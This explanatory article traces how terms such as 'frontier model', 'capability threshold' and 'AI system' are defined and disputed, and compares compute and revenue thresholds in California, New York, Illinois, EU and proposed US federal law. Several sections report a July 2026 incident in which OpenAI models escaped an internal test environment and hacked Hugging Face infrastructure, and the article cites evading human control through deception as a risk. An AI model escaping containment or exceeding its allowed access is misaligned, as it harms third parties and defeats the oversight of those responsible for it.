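# The vocabulary of AI governance: how frontier, capability threshold, compute governance and related terms are defined and disputed

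## Why does the wording of AI rules matter?

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and international agreements meant to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on a few technical terms, including frontier model, capability threshold, systemic risk, compute governance and superintelligence. Legislators, regulators and AI companies define these terms differently, and a company's duties can depend on whose definition applies.

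An incident in July 2026 led to different conclusions under two such definitions. During an internal cybersecurity test, models built by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the European Union's AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, and OpenAI did disclose it to European regulators. California officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

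SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" that involves a "frontier model", so an event that falls outside either definition does not have to be reported. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed the definition of the model, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The gap affected only reporting, and California could still use other laws. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. OpenAI had already asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

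### The basic terms

An AI *model* is the component that developers train. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture that uses them to turn an input into an output. An AI *system* is the product built around one or more models, with an interface, stored instructions, filters and sometimes a database. ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. A *foundation model* is one trained on broad data, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The term dates from 2021. EU legislators later wrote into law the related category of *general-purpose AI model*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

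*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP fall into the EU's category of models with "systemic risk" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*), while California sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

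### What a definition is for

Engineers, social scientists and regulators want different things from a definition of AI. Matthijs Maas distinguished three purposes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 review of 101 definitions of 69 terms from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. People who want to build AI define it to agree on which techniques belong to the field and what its long-term goals are. People who study its effects define it as a technology together with those who make and maintain it. Regulators need a description that officials can use to decide whether a product falls under a rule.

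A term can serve one purpose well and another badly. "Artificial general intelligence", roughly AI with human-like breadth of ability, has long served as a research goal. Maas warns that legal duties based on it would be hard to scope, because people use the term inconsistently and have no agreed way to measure it.

Statutory definitions usually adjust a word's ordinary meaning, and the LawAI review sorts these adjustments by type. A *delimiting* definition sets a precise boundary where ordinary usage has none, as SB 53 does by setting the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP. An *extending* definition includes things that ordinary usage might leave out. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, counted any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly using AI as an AI system. A *narrowing* definition excludes things that the ordinary meaning would cover.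 The EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose models, for example, excludes those that are still in research or prototyping and have not reached the market. Drafters can also combine these types in one clause.

When a statute does not define a term, courts in many jurisdictions use its ordinary meaning. A judge may then read "frontier AI" or "advanced AI" in a sense that no specialist intended.

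The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, whose criteria Maas adopts, sets six requirements for a legal definition. It should not be *over-inclusive*, covering cases the rule was not meant for, or *under-inclusive*, missing cases it was meant for. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Few definitions meet all six requirements. For example, a numerical threshold is precise and easy to apply, but it can go out of date within a few years.

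### Three legal definitions of AI

The broadest term is AI itself. The table compares the US federal definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), the text that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published with an explanatory memorandum in 2024, and Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act.

| | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | OECD, 2024 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
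| How it works | Perceives environments, abstracts perceptions into models, uses the models to formulate options | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| Autonomy and adaptation | No mention | Systems vary in both | Varying levels of autonomy; may adapt after deployment |

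The three definitions are similar because they have a common source. Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions to the OECD's 2019 work, which drew on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The US statute still has the early wording. The OECD revised its text while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, and each text influenced the other.

Two of the revisions respond to changes in the technology. The term "implicit" objectives covers systems that learned their goals from data without programmers writing them down. The word "content" covers chatbots and image generators, although a lawyer could argue that the US text already covers chatbots because they predict the next word.

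None of the three texts mentions size, ability or danger. A spam filter that learned from examples and the models that broke into Hugging Face both count as AI under all three. A legislature that wants to regulate only models like the latter has to add a narrower term, and most disputes over AI vocabulary are about those narrower terms.

Policy documents once leaned toward definitions of AI that compare machines with people. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, using Russell and Norvig's scheme, which separates definitions that take humans as the standard from those that use an ideal, such as correct inference or success at a specified task. Krafft's team treats the ideal kind as the technical, functional one.

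The team first asked 98 AI researchers whether six technologies count as AI. The voice assistant Siri counted for 93% of them, automated licence-plate readers for 80%, software that compares police booking photos for 74% and the Roomba vacuum cleaner for 60%. Only 11% said an infrared camera was AI, and nobody said binoculars were. Just 18 researchers wrote their own definition of AI, and 72% of those definitions used an ideal standard. A second survey offered 86 researchers four ready-made definitions, and 65% picked one that used an ideal standard.

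The team read 40 documents on AI ethics and policy from an inventory covering 2017 to 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% emphasised human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions, compared with 28% of the researchers' definitions.

These numbers describe documents, including some by companies and non-profits, so they are indirect evidence of what policymakers think. The researchers were volunteers, recruited mostly from mailing lists. Still, two surveys and a word count show a gap in the same direction.

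Krafft and colleagues feared that defining AI by its likeness to humans would draw regulators toward hypothetical machines and away from tools already in use, such as licence-plate readers. They recommended the OECD's 2019 definition, which is based on what a system does, and legislators in Washington and Brussels took that approach. The contrast between present tools and hypothetical human-like ones has since weakened. In July 2026, AI models broke into another company's servers, which is the work of a skilled human hacker.

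### Where a model ends and a system begins

All three legal texts describe systems. Definitions of a model are scarcer and looser. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

The OECD has changed how it uses the word "model". In 2019 it described a model as a representation of the system's environment, something like a map that the system consults before acting. In 2022 it combined that idea with the logic that turns inputs into outputs. Its 2024 memorandum describes a model in several ways, including as a component, a representation and an input-output function. The OECD also stated that its definition of an AI system deliberately does not address liability.

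Using "model" and "system" loosely does little harm in a non-binding text, but the EU AI Act attaches separate duties to each term. Article 53 covers providers of general-purpose models, and Article 16 covers providers of high-risk systems. Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers still do not clearly define a model, so a firm that alters someone else's model cannot always tell whether it has become the provider of a new one.

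Sun's team proposes that the model should include any component of the system that consists of trained parameters, along with the architecture needed to run those parameters. By this test, a small trained adapter that a firm attaches to an existing model becomes part of the model. A system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model) does not, and neither does a database that the product searches while answering. The paper is less clear about filters, because its classification puts some trained filters inside the model, while its discussion of EU law treats filters as parts of the system.

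The case of the facial recognition company Clearview AI shows why it matters whether a rule covers a whole AI system or only one component. Clearview collected more than 50 billion facial images from public websites and converted them into numerical faceprints, against which customers could match a photo. The company argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database. A 2022 US settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union also treated the two separately, restricting access to the faceprint database but letting Clearview keep selling the algorithm without it. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints themselves as biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview lost those markets. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law explain most of this contrast, but the algorithm stayed on sale in the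 US because the settlement restricted only the database.

In a Shanghai case, the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, tried to shift blame from their system to the third-party model it used. They argued that sexually explicit output was an inherent capability of the model. The court convicted them in September 2025, citing their changes to the system prompt and their weakening of safety constraints.

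In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI controlled both the service and the model. If another company had trained the model, the company running the service could have shut it down but could not have removed anything from the model's parameters. Liability works best when it falls on whoever can change the part that caused the harm, so courts need to know who controls each part. Companies can settle some of this by contract, and Sun's team does not object as long as an identifiable party bears each duty.

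### From compute to capability to risk

Legislators ultimately care about harm, but nobody can measure in advance the harm a model will do. They use proxies instead, which are measurable things that stand in for it. Laws on advanced AI use training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk.

A practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know whether a rule will apply. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter. In their view, crossing the threshold should trigger closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations and risk assessments, and the results should inform the choice of precautions.

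When the EU drafted the AI Act, training compute predicted a model's capability fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, 90–99% of all training compute at that time went to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. More compute meant larger models and more data, which reliably increased capability. Developers now also rely on later training stages, synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Regulatory frameworks often don't count the compute used for these.

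Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A rule that covered only models above that threshold would miss them. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, even though the change might burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

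A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold each year, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. The same threshold can therefore miss efficient developers while covering others well behind the frontier, and moving it in either direction reduces one problem but worsens the other.

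A proxy closer to capability also has gaps. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a newly pre-trained model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not capture the second stage of training, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

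Risk tracks capability even less closely, because it also depends on the system in which the model is used. A more capable model with strong filters and restricted access may endanger fewer people than a weaker one in a carelessly designed product. A model can also pass rigorous safety tests and then behave differently once another firm adds tools and instructions.

When a legal term does not match the purpose of the law, the LawAI review calls the result *governance misspecification*. This can happen because lawmakers misunderstood the technology or because the technology later changed, as it did with the computer-speed thresholds in US export controls of the 1990s. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is an older example. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and they banned placing such weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send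 nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit, which complied with the treaty's wording but defeated its purpose.

Heim and Koessler propose addressing the weaknesses of compute thresholds by updating them and adding other measures. Updating any term is difficult because lawmakers know too little about a technology early on to choose the right words, and by the time they know more, they may already have put the wrong ones into laws that are hard to change.

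## What does "frontier AI" mean?

Governments and companies often use "frontier AI" to distinguish the most advanced models from systems such as spam filters and licence-plate readers. The term has four meanings. A *relative* definition covers models close to the best that exist at the time. An *absolute* definition covers models above a fixed level, such as an amount of training compute. A *risk-based* definition covers models that could have dangerous capabilities, and an *epistemic* definition covers models that regulators do not yet understand. Many published definitions combine two of these, and a model can meet one definition but not another.

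### Who coined the term

In *Frontier AI*, Nerlich (2023) searched for the phrase in the Oxford English Dictionary, a news database and an index of academic papers. The dictionary cites "frontier technology" from a 1955 article about guided missiles. "Frontier AI" turned up in March 2018, when China Daily reported that China's science minister wanted experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, CIO Magazine described deep learning as "frontier AI research". The earliest academic papers in the search, from 2019, had Chinese authors and dealt with medicine and finance. In these early uses, "frontier" had its ordinary sense of leading-edge, and the tone was neutral or positive.

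In October 2023, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, wrote on social media that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in a July 2023 paper, most of whose authors came from outside OpenAI. The examples of the phrase from 2018, none of which Nerlich traced to OpenAI, also count against Stilgoe's claim.

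As a policy category, however, the term has roots in industry. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had already defined it in May 2023. Thirteen of that paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Seven of the 21 also co-wrote the July paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh had found, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), where four of the 24 authors listed an OpenAI affiliation. The evidence suggests that an overlapping group of company researchers and academics, rather than a single inventor, gave an existing phrase a technical meaning within a few months.

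### The definitions of 2023

Shevlane and colleagues defined frontier models to specify which new models developers should test for extreme risks. A model qualified if its capabilities came close to, or exceeded, the average of the most capable existing models, and if it also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A more capable model can do more things, including harmful ones, and researchers understand a novel model less well. The definition therefore depends partly on how a model compares with others and partly on how well researchers understand it. The team called the definition loose and conceded that measuring "average capabilities" would require many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

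Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model by its risk, as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. In July 2023 they thought no deployed model was yet that dangerous, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might be.

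Under this definition, a model does not have to be among the best to count as frontier AI. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023), a forum post for people who write about AI risk, points out that a future model could qualify by being powerful by 2023 standards, even if it were well behind its competitors on release. A model may also stop qualifying if society develops better defences against the misuse that made it dangerous enough to count.

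Anderljung's team excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, from their definition of frontier AI. One of their examples is a drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The team reasoned that harm from such a model is intended or at least foreseeable, so more targeted laws suit it better. A general model that someone could fine-tune for the same purpose would count as frontier AI.

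The team also said their definition was too imprecise for binding rules. One option they offered was to treat every foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as potentially dangerous, which would replace the risk-based test with an absolute one. The LawAI review lists another absolute definition, which covers models within one order of magnitude of OpenAI's GPT-4 and starts at 2×10^24 FLOP, a threshold fifty times lower.

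Later in July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its original definition, which the LawAI review quotes, covered large, versatile models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, because none can be more capable than the most advanced of them.

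The British government used two definitions in quick succession. In September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the new name in terms close to those of Anderljung's team. For its upcoming summit at Bletchley Park, it chose a relative definition instead. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this definition includes models that only match today's most advanced ones, it avoids the problem in the Forum's wording.

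The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, then endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration kept the phrase "match or exceed" but added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the same summit, had left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A dangerous narrow biology model could therefore count as frontier AI under the declaration but not under the discussion paper.

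The word "today's" is also ambiguous. If it means the day on which someone applies the definition, the standard rises with every new release. If it means November 2023, the standard is fixed, and a model only has to match the systems then behind ChatGPT or Claude.

### Tests with a one-year margin

More recent relative definitions allow models to lag somewhat behind the best. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made this definition wider than "state of the art" so that more organisations could contribute to its work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading AI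 companies, similarly counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier if they are at most a year behind the state of the art.

Suppose a model was the best in the world when it came out in October 2025, and a rival overtook it in February 2026. Under "match or exceed", it left the frontier in February 2026. Under the Forum's test, it stays on the frontier until February 2027, because the test compares it only with models that have been widely deployed for twelve months. The auditing test gives the same date if the lag runs from the rival's release.

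The two tests can give different results if the rival is never released to the general public. A model that stays inside a company, or goes only to selected customers, is not "widely deployed", so the October model would keep its status under the Forum's test. It might still lose that status in February 2027 under the auditing test, depending on whether "state of the art" includes models that the public cannot use. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reported such restrictions in May, when Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because of the models' skill at cyberattack and defence.

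In practice, people often use "frontier model" more loosely, to mean the best model of any leading company. Sexton's memo, written for US policymakers, defines frontier models as the most advanced at a given time, then names seven, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. These seven were probably not all equally advanced.

### Models that regulators do not yet understand

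"Frontier" can also refer to the limits of what people know. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another LawAI publication, discusses adding an epistemic element to the legal definition to separate well-understood models from those that may pose unfamiliar risks.

US chemicals law already makes a distinction of this kind. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company needs clearance before it manufactures a "new chemical substance", defined as any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list of those that companies make or have made in the country. Newness does not depend on toxicity, so a dangerous chemical with a long industrial history is not "new".

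A similar rule for AI would remove a model from the category once regulators understood its capabilities and risks well enough, however powerful it was. Anderljung and colleagues considered a version in which regulation would cover only models more capable than those already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, so the range of covered models would narrow as regulators learned more. But it is hard to tell in advance which of two models will be more capable. A new model may use less compute than one that regulators have cleared and still surpass it because of better data or a more efficient algorithm.

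Officials can look up a chemical on a list, but no comparable list exists for the abilities of an untested model, so an epistemic rule needs either a proxy or an official authorized to classify models case by case. Training compute worked as a proxy for a while. When President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the most capable models had used about half that amount or less, so any model above the threshold would have been novel. Once regulators have seen several such models, the threshold no longer indicates novelty and becomes an ordinary absolute one.

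### Four models compared

The table applies the four meanings to four hypothetical models in December 2026. Last year's leader is the October 2025 model from the example above. The open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, came out recently and is three months behind the best. The biology model only predicts how virulent a pathogen will be. The internal model is unreleased and better than anything on the market. The absolute meaning uses the best general-purpose models of November 2023 as its fixed level.

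| | Relative (within a year of the best) | Absolute (level of November 2023) | Risk-based (general and possibly dangerous) | Epistemic (not yet understood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's leader | Yes, until February 2027 | Yes | Yes, if it could be dangerous | Probably not |
| Open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it could be dangerous | Yes at first |
| Biology model | No | No | No | Possibly |
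| Internal model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under a relative definition, last year's leading model stops being frontier AI once competitors surpass it, although its abilities have not changed. If it could help a novice build a weapon in 2025, it still can, so under a risk-based definition it stays in the category until defences improve. A regulator who wants to prevent that harm has no reason to stop regulating the model because a better one exists. A relative definition is better suited to choosing which companies to audit or invite to an industry forum.

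The open-weight model passes both tests that allow a one-year margin but fails a strict "match or exceed" test from the day of its release. Excluding it could be harmful, because the developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* warns that models behind the frontier may still become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that a larger and more varied group of people will have access to them. The epistemic answer can also change over time, because outside researchers can study the parameters closely, but users can also fine-tune the model into versions that no regulator has examined.

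The biology model may be the most dangerous of the four, but it fails three of the tests because it is not general. The narrow-AI clause in the Bletchley Declaration could still include it, as could an epistemic test that did not require breadth.

The internal model qualifies under all four meanings, but a regulator may not know it exists. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. The Hugging Face incident, for instance, began during an internal test.

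The absolute column separates the general models from the biology model but makes few other distinctions. By late 2026, many unremarkable products meet a standard set at the level of November 2023. Replacing that standard with 10^26 FLOP would make the answers depend only on training compute, regardless of what the models could do.

### Does the word serve industry?

In October 2023, Stilgoe also wrote that the British government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" for the summit and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary. Others objected to the neglect of present harms. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, called the focus "a bit too narrow" and pointed to algorithms already in everyday use, according to The Star's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023). The roboticist Noel Sharkey cited systems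 used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that had proved inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour. PoliticsHome (2023) reported that a study by the advisory firm Global Counsel had found similar criticism among political and business figures as well as academics.

Some evidence supports the charge of industry influence. Company researchers helped write the early definitions, and four companies put "frontier" in the name of their joint body. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* cautioned that people who use the term might seem more sympathetic to industry. It added that "frontier" suggests discovery and innovation and tends to be well received in Washington, although one person associated it with colonial expansion. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulators who rely on companies for expertise may end up with rules biased toward industry,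 and they recommended detailed input from academia and civil society. They also argued that self-regulation would not be enough and that governments might need to license frontier models, which goes further than an industry-friendly agenda would. However, licensing can also protect established companies from new competitors.

The critics were right that the summit's scope left out present harms. The UK government deliberately left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, but said it did not mean to minimise them. It is harder to show that this drew attention away from those harms elsewhere. The final declaration mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, and Stilgoe said he was "pleasantly surprised" by its range of risks, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. His description of the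 risks as mostly imaginary has proved less accurate. Anderljung's team had listed cyberattacks and loss of human control among their examples three years before the Hugging Face incident.

Defenders of a separate category also say it benefits smaller developers. Anderljung's team proposed a clear exemption for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, an amount they estimated would cost nearly $100 million or more. Small companies and university groups would know that the rules did not apply to them. The argument is strong as long as models below the threshold add little risk, which becomes less certain as training becomes more efficient.

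Exempting small developers does not address the complaint about present harms, because a police force that uses a biased older system also falls outside the frontier category. Other laws have to cover such cases. Sexton cites the US Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent but does not restrict the underlying tool.

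## Which models do the frontier AI laws cover?

Most legal definitions use a fixed threshold of training compute. California, New York and Illinois set it at 10^26 operations. The European Union's lower figure of 10^25 only creates a presumption, which a developer can contest. The state laws also reserve most of their duties for companies with high revenue, so two companies with equally capable models can have very different obligations.

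### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models" and defined them twice, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains.

The broad definition covered models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. A model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, economic security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gave weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evading human control as examples, which closely resembled those of Anderljung and colleagues. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop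 customers from using them.

A developer could not tell from this description alone whether it had to report a model, because the order did not specify what level of performance qualified. The order told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duties. Until it did, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold could cover narrow biology models, which most definitions of frontier AI exclude. The states later adopted the 10^26 threshold without the biological one.

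### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 combines four definitions, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation:

- A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
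- A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Because intention counts, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it plans to take past the threshold.

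Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and regularly send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

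Most of a company's duties therefore depend on the revenue test. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) noted that most duties apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and compute tests, and that few models exceeded the compute threshold at the time. Legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

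Revenue is a poor guide to how much a company can spend on training, though it is easier to check than capability. The statute counts gross revenue, including that of affiliates, whether or not it comes from AI. A small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could therefore qualify as a "large frontier developer", even though an independent laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales would not.

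New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the act's own definitions with California's, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it covers a frontier model trained elsewhere but offered to New Yorkers. The law exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models.

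The New York text gives frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the clause on civil penalties refers only to large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to do so.

The New York law generally does not cover customers of AI companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A bank that runs its customer service on a frontier model has no duties under the act, whatever its revenue.

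Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many duties start in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law uses the same 10^26 threshold and counts later modifications toward it. The law's main addition is that large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year.

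### The European presumption

The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" rather than "frontier". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", as shown by appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and it must consider criteria that include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

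According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), a model has high-impact capabilities under the Act if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. Because this comparison is hard to make, Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses that threshold.

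The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Evidence that the company is small or the model was cheap would not address how capable the model is by comparison. Rebuttal should become easier as a model ages, because its training compute stays the same while the most advanced models improve.

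The lower threshold covers many more models than the higher one. By June 2025, 12 developers had released 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures that Rijo reports. The first model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, came out only in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that neither threshold has a strong technical basis. It also cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although legislators chose that threshold to cover only a handful of systems.

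### The federal proposals

Two texts in the US House of Representatives would add a federal definition, but neither is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before formally introducing it (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft uses the states' 10^26 threshold but also requires a minimum revenue. A company must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

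On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), developed as part of the same framework. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could change by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The bill measures company size by both revenue and AI spending. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) describes a "large" tier for companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and a "very large" tier for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*).

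Adding a spending test changes which companies count as large. A laboratory with $300 million in revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI would be large under the federal FRONTIER Act but not in California. The reverse is true of a software company with $3 billion in revenue and $400 million in AI spending. A laboratory with no revenue would not count as large under either, however much it spent.

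The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to debate and amend it that month (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

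### What crossing a threshold settles

A compute threshold is *necessary* if a law can cover only models above it, and *sufficient* if crossing it is enough for a model to be covered. For general-purpose models, the placeholder threshold in Biden's order was both. In the state laws, crossing 10^26 operations is necessary for any duty to apply and sufficient to make a foundation model a frontier model. It is not sufficient to make the company a large frontier developer, which also depends on revenue.

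*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the EU threshold as sufficient but not necessary. A model below 10^25 can still qualify through its capabilities or by designation. Exceeding the threshold is sufficient only by default, because a developer can rebut the presumption that the model qualifies.

| Text | Status | Training compute | Effect of crossing it | Test of company size |
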